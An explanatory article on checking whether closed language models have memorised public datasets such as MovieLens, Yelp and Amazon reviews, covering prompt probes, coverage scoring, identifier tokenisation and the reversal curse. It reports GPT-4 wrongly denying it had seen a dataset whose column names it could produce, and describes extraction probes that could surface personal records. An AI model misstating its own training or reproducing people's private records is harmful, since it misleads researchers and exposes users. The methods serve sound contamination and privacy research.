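# Checking whether a closed language model has memorised a dataset by asking it about identifiers and records

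## What the check is meant to find out

Large language models learn from huge collections of text, mostly from the web, where researchers also publish their datasets. A model may therefore have been trained on a public dataset before anyone tests it on that dataset. If the model is *closed*, meaning that outsiders can only prompt it, they cannot look up whether this happened. Researchers often ask the model about particular entries instead, such as a user or a review, and compare its answers with the dataset.

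Suppose a researcher wants a closed model to predict ratings in a public review dataset with 10,000 users. The researcher plans to show the model some of each user's past ratings and score its predictions of the rest. Before starting, the researcher switches off web search, picks 100 of the user IDs and asks the model what it knows about each. This takes little effort and seems a sensible precaution, but how much the answers can establish depends on which of at least four questions the researcher wants to answer.

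### What an outsider can observe

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A *prompt* is the text that a user sends to the model. The *sampling temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each next token. At 0, the model always chooses the most likely token, and at higher values it chooses less likely ones more often.

The researcher sees the text the model returns and, with some providers, the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The company keeps the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the training data private. Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, designed their tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for someone who has only the text output. This is usually called black-box access. Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, contrast it with white-box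 access, where the tester can also read the model's parameters and intermediate computations.

Published weights would not be enough to establish whether the dataset was in the training data. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, needed models whose complete training data is public, which ruled out most models with open weights. For the three that qualified, they built searchable indexes of the training text, one of them 52 terabytes in size, and could look a passage up. With a closed model, researchers can only infer from its behaviour whether the dataset was included.

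### The parts of a user-item dataset

Review and rating datasets mostly share one layout, and GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003) is the most familiar example. Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, found it in 17.2% of the papers at one leading conference on recommender systems in 2024 and in 22% at another. GroupLens is a research group at the University of Minnesota that runs a film-recommendation site, and the dataset holds 1,000,209 ratings by 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000. It comes as three text files. A public notebook that loads them, also called *MovieLens 1M Dataset*, displays their first rows, which in the files' own format look like this:

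```
movies.dat     1::Toy Story (1995)::Animation|Children's|Comedy
users.dat      1::F::1::10::48067
ratings.dat    1::1193::5::978300760
```

The line from the film file gives a film's number, title and genres. The line from the user file is a coded profile, which can be read using the code list GroupLens supplies. User 1 is listed as female, under 18, a school student and living in the US postal area 48067. Users volunteered these details and GroupLens did not check them, so a "correct" answer about user 1 is one that matches the file, even if the file is wrong about the person. The line from the ratings file records that user 1 gave film 1193, *One Flew Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, five stars on 31 December 2000.

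Each line is a *record*, and the numbers that point to users and films are *identifiers*. The three kinds of record differ in how much is written about them elsewhere on the web. Thousands of pages discuss *Toy Story*, but hardly anyone outside this dataset has a reason to write about "user 1". A model would probably reproduce some kinds better than others, and Di Palma and colleagues did get far more film titles than user profiles out of GPT-4o.

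The researcher's plan has a gap because the user records and ratings are in separate files. Asking the model about a user ID alone tests whether it can recall something like a line of the user file. The study will score the ratings, and a model could have memorised either file without the other.

### Why anyone checks

One reason to check is that a good score on memorised test data is weak evidence of how well a model will do on new data. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Benchmark Leakage Trap* by deliberately contaminating an open model, Vicuna-7B. They trained a small set of add-on weights on a 10% sample of MovieLens-1M that included part of the test set, then built the same recommender, BinLLM, on the clean and contaminated models. They measured AUC, the chance that the recommender ranks something the user liked above something the user did not, so guessing scores 0.5.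 With the clean model, AUC was about 0.74 both on user-film pairs from the leaked sample and on pairs that had not leaked. With the contaminated model, it rose by 29.3%, to 0.96, on the leaked pairs, but by only 2.6%, to 0.76, on the others. A combined score would therefore overstate how well the recommender would work for new users.

The size of that effect is not a good estimate for the review dataset, because the contaminated model had just finished training on the benchmark in a format close to the task, whereas a model trained on a web crawl that happens to include a copy of a dataset has had much weaker exposure. Zhang and colleagues call their result a conservative lower bound, arguing that full training can store more than small add-on weights can. That argument concerns capacity and doesn't address the difference in exposure. Contamination can also lower scores. When they trained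 the add-on weights only on unrelated datasets, BinLLM's AUC on MovieLens-1M fell by 15.5%.

Released models show the problem too. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four open base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants, on 20 benchmarks. The test let each model keep writing after it answered a question, and counted the other test questions it wrote out in full, with their answers, when these were not in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science benchmark. If every reproduced question counts as wrong, its average score over the whole suite drops from 85.17 to 68.55, and it falls from first among the four models to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base loses only 1.5 points. Without the leak, ERNIE might have scored higher than 68.55, since it would presumably have got some of those questions right anyway, or lower, if the test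 missed other leaks.

The other reason for checking is that the records are about people. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, point out that people keep some expectation of privacy even for public information when someone repurposes it to train a model, and that European law gives them rights to see, correct and erase their data. A line with sex, age band, occupation and postcode reveals a fair amount about someone. GroupLens seems to have become more careful, since its later, larger release of ten million ratings gives no demographic information, only an ID for each user. Free-text reviews can reveal more than any profile field, such as a name or a medical complaint. A model that repeats these records adds little harm if anyone can still download the file, but it may add a lot if the owner has withdrawn the dataset or now requires an agreement to access it.

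A researcher worried about the study's validity should ask the model about the ratings held back for the test, while one worried about the users should ask about profiles and review texts.

### Four questions that papers run together

Published checks often test one question and draw conclusions about another. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) studies whether an attacker can tell whose data is in a recommender's prompt. To check whether memorised training data might distort its results, it showed three open models all but the last of each user's interactions and asked for the last one. The models got it right for 0.03% to 0.22% of users on MovieLens-1M, and the rate was too low to measure on a book dataset and a beauty-products dataset. The paper concluded that memorised training data was unlikely to have affected its results. That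 may well be true, but the test measured only how often one prompt succeeded. *GLoSS* (2025), which presents a recommender built on Llama 3 models, extrapolates from one dataset to another. It cites someone else's average of 5.82% for Llama-3.1 8B on MovieLens-1M, and on that basis considers the risk low for its own experiments, which use Amazon data.

For one user in the review dataset, the questions are these:

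- *Exposure*: was this user's record in the model's training data?
- *Memorisation*: does the trained model store the record, so that it can reproduce or recognise it better than guessing allows?
- *Recall*: does this particular prompt bring the record out?
- *Leakage*: did any of this change the study's result, or expose the person?

Researchers use "leakage" in two senses. In evaluation research, it means that test data got into the model before the test. In privacy research, it means that private data came out of the model. The OpenBookQA questions in ERNIE leaked in the evaluation sense but exposed nobody's private data. A phone number that a model repeats from an old web page is a privacy leak even if no benchmark contains it. A held-back review signed with its writer's full name could leak in both senses. A test record has leaked in the evaluation sense once the model has been exposed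 to it, whether or not the exposure changed the model's score.

A model can be trained on data without memorising it permanently. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on text that included benchmark questions, some repeated 144 times. After further training on clean text, about 100 tokens per parameter, a model with 124 million parameters did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen. They also gave a larger model, OLMo-7B, four passes over some benchmarks partway through its training, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. The next 13% of its remaining training removed 87% of that gain. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports significant forgetting, with a hint that the effects of intensive contamination may not disappear entirely.

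Memorisation seems to depend on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the training data. Wei and colleagues inserted texts up to 256 times into training corpora of two sizes, and found that models memorised a password that appeared once in the small corpus better than the same password in the large one. A model may therefore retain very little of a review dataset that appeared once in a very large crawl. But repetition had more effect on the larger model they tested. With the same amount of training text, four repetitions raised accuracy by 5 points in the 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in the 1.6-billion-parameter one. Closed models are far larger than either, so the researcher cannot assume that the effect of exposure has faded.

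Memorisation without recall is easier to demonstrate, because it only requires changing the prompt. In the *Elephants Never Forget* tests, Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 in an ordinary chat for the column names of FICO, a credit dataset. It replied that it did not know them because it had never seen the dataset in training. When they first gave it worked examples from other datasets, it produced the names. A model's statement about its own training is therefore poor evidence. The example is limited, though, because column names are facts about a dataset rather than records from it, and every test for memorised rows of FICO came out negative.

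When Barmina and colleagues prompted their models with the first 50 tokens of a training document, between 0.14% and 0.52% of the outputs were verbatim passages of training text at least 50 tokens long. With everyday sentences as prompts, the figure was at most 0.03%. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the prompt made a similar difference to Kimi K3.1 Pro. While working on programming tasks, the model mentioned rules that appear only in the hidden grading tests on 9 of 63 tasks. When the prompt steered it into listing its instructions, it mentioned such rules on 34 of 66. An automatic judge counted the mentions, so the exact figures may be somewhat off, but the gap is wide.

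Finally, recall can be harmless. Barmina and colleagues tested models with no prompt or a single common word, as well as with 50-token prompts. In three of four combinations of model and corpus, the models reproduced about as much training text without the longer prompts, or more. Most of it was software licences, code and templates that occur many times, and reproducing these harms no one's privacy. In the review dataset, the equivalent would be a model that completes the name of a well-known product.

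The amount a model has memorised does not determine how much its score changes. *Data Contamination* (2022) measured the two separately while varying when the test data appeared in training. Memorisation was highest when the data appeared in the middle of training, but the advantage on the test was highest, at up to 17%, when the data appeared early. In that case, the advantage exceeded the measurable memorisation. Leaked data can therefore affect a score more than a memorisation test indicates.

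## How the prompts are designed and scored

To probe a closed model, a researcher usually gives it part of a record and compares its answer with the rest. Which part to give matters a great deal, because a model can fail one probe and pass another on the same table. For the examples below, suppose that one line of the review dataset gives a user ID, a product, a star rating, the time of posting in seconds and the review text:

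```
U04417,Kestrel kettle,2,1552061294,"Lid jams. My parrot now copies the whistle."
```

### Asking the model what it knows

The prompt "Have you seen the file reviews.csv?" supplies only a name and asks for a yes or no, so the researcher has nothing to check the answer against. GPT-4 denied knowing the FICO dataset even though it could produce the column names, which is one reason not to rely on such answers. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a more general reason, reporting that language models' descriptions of themselves fit other models about as well. The paper is about how models behave, not what they were trained on, but it would be surprising if they could describe their training data more accurately.

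A good prompt asks for something checkable, such as "List the columns of reviews.csv in order." When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the possible occupations in Adult, a table of US census incomes, it listed them correctly. But documentation and tutorials repeat such facts, so a model can learn them without being trained on the rows. Bordt and colleagues therefore distinguish between knowing about a dataset, learning its statistical patterns, and memorising its entries.

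A model that has learned a dataset's patterns can write convincing rows that are not in it. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave the right column names for a heart dataset and produced "realistic rows", and concludes that strong models may replicate datasets. The column names are good evidence that GPT-4o had learned about the table, but only comparing the rows with the file could show whether they were real.

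### Looking up an identifier

The most direct probe supplies an identifier and asks for everything attached to it, for example "Complete this line of the review dataset, or answer Unknown: U04417,". Di Palma and colleagues used this design on MovieLens-1M. They tried prompts with worked examples, prompts without them, and prompts that call for step-by-step reasoning, and found that worked examples did best. Their final prompt tells the model to act as the dataset and return the exact value for a given key, such as a film number, or "Unknown" if it cannot identify the key. The prompt then gives several solved lookups, followed by the ID being tested. For the ratings, a similar prompt shows user IDs with films and asks for a user's next film.

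Oddly, the prompt tells the model to reply with only the value and also to think step by step. It is hard to say how much this matters. Di Palma and colleagues did not search automatically for the best wording, so another prompt might bring out more memorised data.

The worked examples in the MovieLens study come from the dataset itself. They show the model how the file codes sex, age and occupation, which helps it guess. Bordt and colleagues take their examples from other datasets, so the examples teach the task without revealing anything about the table being tested. The researcher with the review dataset could do the same by using lines from a different set of reviews.

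A lookup can miss a record that the model would produce from a different prompt. For example, a model might continue the kettle review from its first few words without associating that text with "U04417".

### Continuing the dataset's file

Tables usually circulate as text files with one row per line, and a model can memorise such a file like any other text. Bordt and colleagues built four tests on this in 2024:

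- *Header test.* The prompt supplies the first rows of the file, breaks off in the middle of one and asks for the rest. For the reviews, it could be "Continue this file exactly:" and the first six lines. Bordt and colleagues cut each file at four places near the top and kept the best continuation. A model passed if it completed at least the next row.
- *Row completion.* The prompt supplies consecutive rows from a random place in the file and asks for the next one, for example "Here are lines 5,201 to 5,210. Write line 5,211." This can miss a memorised table if the researcher's copy has its rows in a different order from the copy in the training data.
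- *Feature completion.* The prompt supplies a whole row except for one highly distinctive value: "U04417 gave the Kestrel kettle 2 stars and wrote 'Lid jams. My parrot now copies the whistle.' Give the exact timestamp." It can miss a model that has stored the review but not the timestamp, and it needs a column whose values are hard to guess.
- *First token.* The prompt is the same as for row completion, but only the first token of the answer counts. If the rows are in random order, a model that has never seen the file cannot do better than always giving the commonest first token. A pass therefore requires many attempts and a statistical comparison.

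Bordt and colleagues ran these tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 11 tables. Six had been freely available online since before 2021: Iris (flower measurements), Wine, the Titanic passenger list, a diabetes table, Adult and California Housing. The other five were controls. Spaceship Titanic is an invented dataset from a 2022 competition, released after the main models' training data ended. The researchers made two more tables from a 2022 US census survey and one from intensive-care data. The fifth, FICO, is available only after registration. An earlier version of the study also used a pneumonia dataset that has never been released online.

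Both models passed the header test on all six older tables and failed it on all five controls. The other tests divided the older tables. This table shows how many answers matched exactly, out of 250 attempts unless it gives another total:

| Dataset | Next row, GPT-3.5 | Next row, GPT-4 | Distinctive value, GPT-3.5 | Distinctive value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 194 | 222 | 238 | 236 |
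| Iris | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | no suitable column | no suitable column |
| Wine | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 77 of 178 | 131 of 178 |
| Diabetes | 18 | 79 | 237 | 243 |
| Adult | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| California Housing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FICO | 1 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Spaceship Titanic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

On the remaining controls, with 25 attempts per test, neither model completed a row and neither got more than two distinctive values right.

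GPT-3.5's score on the diabetes dataset depended heavily on the prompt design. It completed only 7% of the rows but 95% of the distinctive values. To complete a row, it had to reproduce all nine values for the next patient in the table. In the distinctive-value test, the prompt included the patient's other eight values, which identified the patient. A researcher who had tried only row completion might have concluded that GPT-3.5 had memorised little of this table.

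For Adult, both models could continue the top of the file but completed no random rows or distinctive values. GPT-4 predicted the first token correctly 27% of the time, against 26% for the baseline. Bordt and colleagues suggest that the models can continue the top of the file because programming notebooks so often print a table's first few rows. Passing the header test is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised data about user 5,211 in the review dataset.

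The counts for FICO were small, and one correctly completed row was one of many duplicates that consist only of the number −9. Bordt and colleagues judged every count by hand against how much the values vary, and so treated the FICO results as no evidence of memorisation. That seems right here, but someone else might judge the same counts differently, so it would be safer to set a threshold before running the test.

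*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses a newer probe in which the prompt contains labelled rows from every class but one, and the model has to label rows from the missing class. Nothing in the prompt reveals the missing label, so correct answers must come from what the model had already learned. The model could still have learned only general facts about the dataset, or about irises, without memorising any rows. The probe would not work for star ratings, because even if the researcher withheld all one-star reviews, the model would already have learned that one star is a possible rating.

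### Filling in surprising words

With free text, the tester can instead hide one word that is hard to guess and ask the model to supply it, using a prompt such as "Fill in the missing word: Lid jams. My ____ now copies the whistle." The prompt contains the rest of the review, so the model only has to supply "parrot".

Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, choose the words by *surprisal*, which measures how unexpected a word is in its context:

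```
surprisal(word) = −log P(word | context)
```

A closed model may not reveal these probabilities, so the researchers take them from BERT, a small open model that is unlikely to have memorised much. They hide a word if BERT's log-probability for it is below −12, or if BERT ranks more than 2,000 other words above it. They test up to ten words per passage, one at a time, with a prompt that tells the closed model to guess even if it is unsure. A passage counts as memorised if the model restores at least two of the hidden words, since one could be a lucky guess. In novels, the researchers can skip BERT and hide the characters' names.

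They tested this on 8,000 book excerpts, about half from well-known older books and half from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. With names as the hidden words, the probe flagged 75% of the older excerpts for GPT-4. Its *precision*, the share of flagged excerpts that came from older books, was 82%. When they had GPT-4 continue each excerpt from its first 50 words and measured the overlap with the original, precision was 57%, not much better than chance. On news articles, the masked-word probe's precision for GPT-4 was at most 70%, and at that setting it flagged only 14% of the articles that the model had allegedly memorised.

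The 82% precision depends on half the excerpts being from older books, and it implies that the probe also flagged about 16% of the excerpts GPT-4 could not have seen. If one in ten reviews in a dataset were memorised and the probe worked equally well on reviews, only about a third of those it flagged would be memorised. Ordinary reviews are probably also harder to identify than famous novels, which appear all over the web.

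The probe responds to heavy contamination. When Ravichander and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share of hidden words the model restored rose from 17% to 90%. They also report slight evidence that GPT-4 had seen the test questions of ARC, a school science benchmark. This is less convincing, because one of the restored words was "photosynthesis", which many students could fill in from a question about what the process produces.

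This probe cannot show whether a model has memorised a review with no surprising word to hide, such as "Great product, works well".

### Choosing the true passage

A model may recognise a text that it cannot reproduce. The last design therefore uses multiple-choice questions, such as "Which of these four reviews appears word for word in the dataset?", followed by the kettle review and three paraphrases of it. Random guessing gets a quarter of these questions right on average.

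In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) used DE-COP, an existing version of this test, to check whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books from O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher. They divided 34 books into passages of about 120 words and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase each passage three times. They then showed the model being tested each original and its three paraphrases in all 24 possible orders, so that a preference for, say, option A would cancel out. The *guess rate* is the share of questions in which the model picks the original.

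The guess rate alone can be misleading. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even on books published after its training data ended, compared with 57% for GPT-4o Mini and 31% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Better models are better at telling human writing from a machine paraphrase, whether or not they have seen the text. A score of 80% from GPT-4o on the review dataset would therefore be almost no evidence that it had memorised the data.

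Rosenblat and colleagues therefore compared older books, which could have been in the training data, with books too new to have been included. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same statistic as the AUC used earlier to score recommenders. If every older book is paired with every newer one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the older book has the higher guess rate, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% would mean that the guess rates did not separate the two groups.

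GPT-4o scored 82% on the paywalled text, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 96%. The paper's book list gives 19 older books and only five newer ones for this comparison, which makes 95 pairs, and the older book scored higher in about 78 of them. The score is not the share of books that were in the training data, or the probability that any one of them was.

Older and newer books can also differ in topic and vocabulary, and a model might pick up on that. Rosenblat and colleagues argue that changes in language over time are unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ended at the same time, scored only 56%. This supports their conclusion, but GPT-4o Mini is a weaker model and might be worse at using such changes. The result makes it likely that GPT-4o's training data included at least some of the paywalled text, but it doesn't show which books.

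The test works much better on long documents than on short ones. When Rosenblat and colleagues compared single passages instead of whole books, GPT-4o's score fell to 64%. Ravichander and colleagues tried DE-COP on 600 single passages with GPT-3.5 and got a precision of 58%, compared with 85% for hidden names. Most reviews are shorter than one of these passages, so the result for a single review would be weak evidence, though an average over thousands might show something about the dataset.

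In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) apply multiple-choice probes to tables. They ask a model either to choose among five ways to fill the gaps in a row or to pick the one real row out of five. They built these probes after tests by Bordt and colleagues found no sign of the Adult dataset in six open-weight models, and they report contamination in four of eight well-known datasets. However, they count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than picking at random. This is a low threshold, because a model could pass by always choosing the most common-looking values, without having seen any of the rows. They also compare each model with baselines that exploit how common the values are, and regard beating those as stronger evidence.

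### Scoring the answers

For probes that ask for a record, the usual summary is *coverage*. Di Palma and colleagues define it for films, users and ratings separately, in each case as

```
Cov(S, P) = |{ r in S : LLM(P(id_r)) = fields_r }| / |S|
```

Here S is the set of tested records, P is the prompt, id_r is the identifier of record r and fields_r is what the answer must contain. Coverage is the fraction of tested records for which the answer is an exact match. It depends on the prompt as well as the model, and it includes lucky guesses.

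A match depends on which fields the model must get right. Di Palma and colleagues required only the ID and title for a film, but sex, age, occupation and postcode for a user. For a rating, they required the user and film IDs and ignored the number of stars, although their definition of a memorised interaction includes it. The choice of fields affects how easily a model can score by guessing. It will guess a two-valued field such as sex correctly about half the time, but a five-digit postcode is much harder to guess. In the review study, the model will have to predict the stars, so a match needs to include them.

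Exact matching can be too strict. For example, MovieLens lists one film as "Matrix, The (1999)", and a model that answers "The Matrix" has presumably identified it. The researcher can set a few matching rules in advance, such as ignoring capitals and the position of "The", and report the score with and without them.

Approximate matching is riskier, especially for tables. Common measures include *Levenshtein distance*, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another, and the share of fields that agree. Bordt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new rows for Adult. On average, each row agreed with its closest real row on 13.3 of 15 values, but none was an exact copy. Such high agreement isn't enough to show recall, because real rows in Adult agree with their closest neighbour on almost as many values, 12.7 on average.

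The denominator for coverage should include refusals and answers of "Unknown". If a researcher asks about 100 users and the model gives 3 correct records, 7 wrong ones and 90 replies of "Unknown", coverage is 3%. Leaving out the "Unknown" replies would give 30%, which is the model's accuracy on the records it attempted. That accuracy is also worth reporting, because a model that guesses for all 100 users and gets 3 right has the same coverage but gives weaker evidence of recall. Refusals should also be reported separately, since a model may refuse to discuss a person for reasons unrelated to what it has stored.

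Some designs rule out such replies. Rosenblat and colleagues limited answers to one token and adjusted the settings so that the model would choose A, B, C or D. Forcing a choice reveals recognition too weak to appear when the model can decline to answer, but it also adds guesses, so the results mean little without a baseline. If the prompt includes an "Unknown" option, a cautious model may choose it even for records it could have partly recalled. Researchers could run the probe both with and without that option if their budget allows.

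### Settings to fix and report

Most of these studies set the temperature to 0 so that the model gives its most likely answer. Di Palma and colleagues also fixed the random seed at 42 and left the other sampling controls neutral. A hosted model may still give different answers to the same prompt, and some providers do not let users set the temperature. Repeating at least some of the prompts would help show how much the answers vary.

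Sampling many times at a higher temperature can find records that are missing from the model's most likely answer. If a prompt produces a record in 5% of samples, a single attempt will usually fail, but 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But they also give a model that is only guessing 20 chances to be right, so the researcher must report the number of attempts and use the same number for any control records.

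Each probe should start in a fresh conversation. Otherwise, an earlier prompt may contain the answer, or the model may copy the style of its last reply and keep saying "Unknown". Web search must be off, because the model could use it to find the file. Any feature that carries information over from earlier chats must also be off, particularly if the researcher has ever pasted part of the dataset into a chat.

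The report of a check should also include the full prompt, the worked examples, the date and the exact model version, not just "GPT-4". Bordt and colleagues found that their memorisation results hardly changed between versions, but the newer version knew more about one of their control datasets, Spaceship Titanic. The dataset came out after the training data for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 ended, whereas the January 2024 version had data up to December 2023 and knew the table's column names. Providers can also change what a model will repeat. Ravichander and colleagues tried prompts from the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleged that GPT-4 reproduced the newspaper's articles almost word for word. By May 2024, they could no longer get exact copies, probably because OpenAI had trained the model further or begun to filter its output.

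## Identifiers that mean nothing outside the dataset

The identifier in the prompt partly determines whether a lookup can succeed. A film's title means something outside its dataset, unlike a random string that a company assigned to a customer.

### Four kinds of identifier

| Kind | Example | What it gives away | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Toy Story (1995) | a great deal | all over the web |
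| Running number | user 4417 | perhaps the order of joining | in countless unrelated datasets |
| Product code | B088SZDGXG | little, except to someone who knows the scheme | shop pages and their addresses |
| Encoded string | Ha3iJu77CxlrFm-vQRs_8g | nothing | copies of the dataset, links to a profile |

The last example comes from Yelp, which publishes a large set of business reviews for research. According to Yelp's documentation, reproduced in a Google Dataset Search listing, every user, business and review has a unique 22-character string. The strings use 64 possible characters (capital and small letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore). Older field notes, copied in notebook.community's *descriptive statistics*, call the business ID an "encrypted business id".

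McAuley Lab's *Amazon Reviews'23*, which has 571.54 million reviews, contains two kinds of identifier, user IDs and product codes. The example user ID is AEYORY2AVPMCPDV57CE337YU5LXA, a string of 28 capital letters and digits. Product codes have 10 characters. Versions of a product in different colours or sizes usually share a second code, the parent ID. The documentation warns that the product column in earlier releases held this parent ID, so a model that had memorised an earlier release might give a code that looks wrong when checked against the 2023 data.

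The user IDs have changed as well. The example in UCSD's *Amazon product data*, an earlier release, is A2SUAM1J3GNN3B, which has only 14 characters. If the two examples are typical, a customer who appears in both releases has two different IDs, and a lookup with the new ID would fail even if the model had memorised the old one.

### Why encoded strings are hard to recall

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has single tokens for common words and splits everything else into fragments. GPT-2's tokenizer has one token for "have", but it needed up to four when Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, replaced some of the letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. A Yelp ID probably splits into a dozen or more fragments, at places unrelated to the user. Each fragment also occurs in many other strings, so no single fragment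 identifies the user, and the model must have stored the whole sequence to do so.

Writing the ID out is harder still. A model can work out many of the words in an ordinary sentence from grammar and topic, but it can't do this with a random string, and one wrong fragment makes the answer wrong. A model with an 80% chance of getting each of 14 fragments right would produce the whole ID only about 4% of the time.

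Colacicco and colleagues suggest that this splitting explains why they could extract almost no MovieLens users or ratings from two small Llama models. They did not test this explanation, and it fits Yelp better than MovieLens, whose user IDs are numbers of at most four digits and need very few tokens.

Enough repetition can make up for the splitting. Wei, Wang and Jia also tested BLOOM-176B, an open model, on *hashes* from its training data. A hash is a random-looking string of fixed length that a program computes from a file or message. They could reliably detect hashes that had occurred at least 90 times by measuring the probability the model assigned to each one. Getting the model to write out a hash would presumably take more repetitions.

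Most user IDs occur far less often than that. The average user's ID appears about 10 times in a single copy of the Amazon review file and about 3.5 times in Yelp's, once per review. More copies online would raise the count, although developers usually try to remove duplicates before training.

Very active users are an exception. *MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models such as GPT-5 use a customer's history, includes only Amazon customers with many reviews. Its book reviewers had at least 1,002 interactions each, so each of their IDs should occur about a thousand times or more in one copy of the data. A lookup would be more likely to succeed for these users than for a random sample.

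A model may also have been trained on a review without its ID. In Datarade's *Yelp Customer Reviews & Ratings Data*, a vendor's listing of data that can be collected from Yelp's website, the reviewer's name is given as "Aaron F." and the user ID appears only in the link to the profile. People who prepare web pages for training usually keep the visible text and drop the link addresses, which would remove the ID but not the review.

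Some research copies have the review text or the IDs, but not both. One version of the Yelp data for sentiment classification, also in the Google Dataset Search results, has 598,000 reviews and just two columns, the class and the text. McAuley Lab offers ratings-only files, which have IDs but no text. A model trained only on copies like these could memorise reviews and IDs without any way to connect them. Other copies include both. For example, harazdovskiy (2022) posted raw Yelp rows on GitHub, in *Example of 7m json dataset*, with the IDs next to the review text.

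Many researchers also renumber the users in their copy of a dataset. Recommender software usually needs users numbered consecutively from 0 or 1, so a script replaces each original ID with the next free number. The label "user 4417" in a researcher's file may therefore never have appeared online. Another lab's copy may use the same number for someone else, because the numbering depends on which users the lab removed and the order in which the script read the file. A model could have memorised every original record and still fail a lookup for user 4417. The researcher should find the table that links the new numbers to the original IDs, and ask about the original IDs.

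### From ID to text and from text to ID

Asking a model for the review that belongs to an ID is a different test from asking for the ID that belongs to a review. Most language models learn to predict each token from the ones before it, so the order of the columns in the training file matters. In Yelp's review file, the user ID comes before the text, so training on it teaches a model to predict the text from the ID. In the Amazon example, the ID comes after the text, so the model learns to predict the ID from the text. Given an Amazon user ID, it might continue with the next review in the file, which could be by someone else.

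Researchers call the failure to reverse a learned fact the *reversal curse*. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied it with made-up facts, such as "Daphne Barrington directed the film *A Journey through Time*". The training text gave many of the facts in both directions, but the test facts in only one. Models trained in the usual way, to predict the next token, got close to 0% of the reversed test questions right.

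The researchers raised accuracy on reversed questions with a different kind of training. They showed Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, each sentence with some words hidden and trained it to write the full sentence. Its accuracy rose to 45% for the invented celebrities and 17% for facts about nonsense words, but fell back to 0% when they never hid the word that the reversed question asks for. By analogy, a model trained on Yelp's file would need some training that made it predict the ID from the review.

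Even then, Coda-Forno and colleagues found that the model seemed to store the two directions as separate entries. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) also traces the problem to word order. In its controlled experiments, models could handle inverse relations, and training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical.

So the reversal curse still affected ordinary next-token training in early 2026, at least for facts that the training text gave in only one order. Well-known facts appear on the web in both orders, but the link between a review and its encoded ID probably appears only in the file's order. Companies don't publish enough about how they train closed models for researchers to know whether they have removed the problem. The safest approach is to run the probe in both directions and give more weight to a failure in the file's order.

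*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a statement does not always produce a valid question. If hundreds of people wrote "Great product", that text has no single correct user ID. In the other direction, the example user in Yelp's documentation has written 56 reviews, and any of them would correctly answer "What did this user write?" The researcher should pick reviews whose text is unique in the dataset, and name the product when asking for a particular user's review.

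### How much a hit and a miss count

Encoded IDs are hard to recall, but they are also practically impossible to guess. The number of possible strings with 22 characters from an alphabet of 64 is

```
64^22 = 2^132 ≈ 5.4 × 10^39
```

The number of valid Yelp IDs is probably 16 times smaller. The documentation's examples and harazdovskiy's rows contain nine different IDs, all ending in A, Q, g or w. IDs end this way when a program writes 16 bytes in base64, a standard way of turning binary data into text. Sixteen bytes contain 128 bits and each character holds six, so the first 21 characters hold 126 bits and the last holds the remaining two, which allow four possible values. That leaves 2^128 IDs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If a model made a million random guesses at one user's ID, the chance that any of them was right would be about 3 in 10^33.

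A single exact hit is therefore close to conclusive evidence that the model was trained on some text containing that ID, provided the ID was not in the prompt, an earlier chat or a web search. The text could have been a GitHub post like harazdovskiy's, so one hit does not show that the model saw the whole dataset.

The IDs in the made-up review dataset are less random. If its 10,000 users are numbered U00001 to U10000, a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Over 100 questions, the chance of at least one correct guess is about 1%, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 20,000.

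These odds apply only when the model has to produce the ID, not when it gets the ID in the prompt and has to produce something easy to guess, such as the star rating.

A miss is much weaker evidence than a hit. Suppose a model was trained on the Yelp data and gives the correct ID for one review in 1,000. If a researcher asks about 100 reviews, there is about a 90% chance that every answer will be wrong. If the model was never trained on the data, every answer will almost certainly be wrong. A researcher who began by thinking exposure was 50% likely should still think it is about 47.5% likely after 100 misses.

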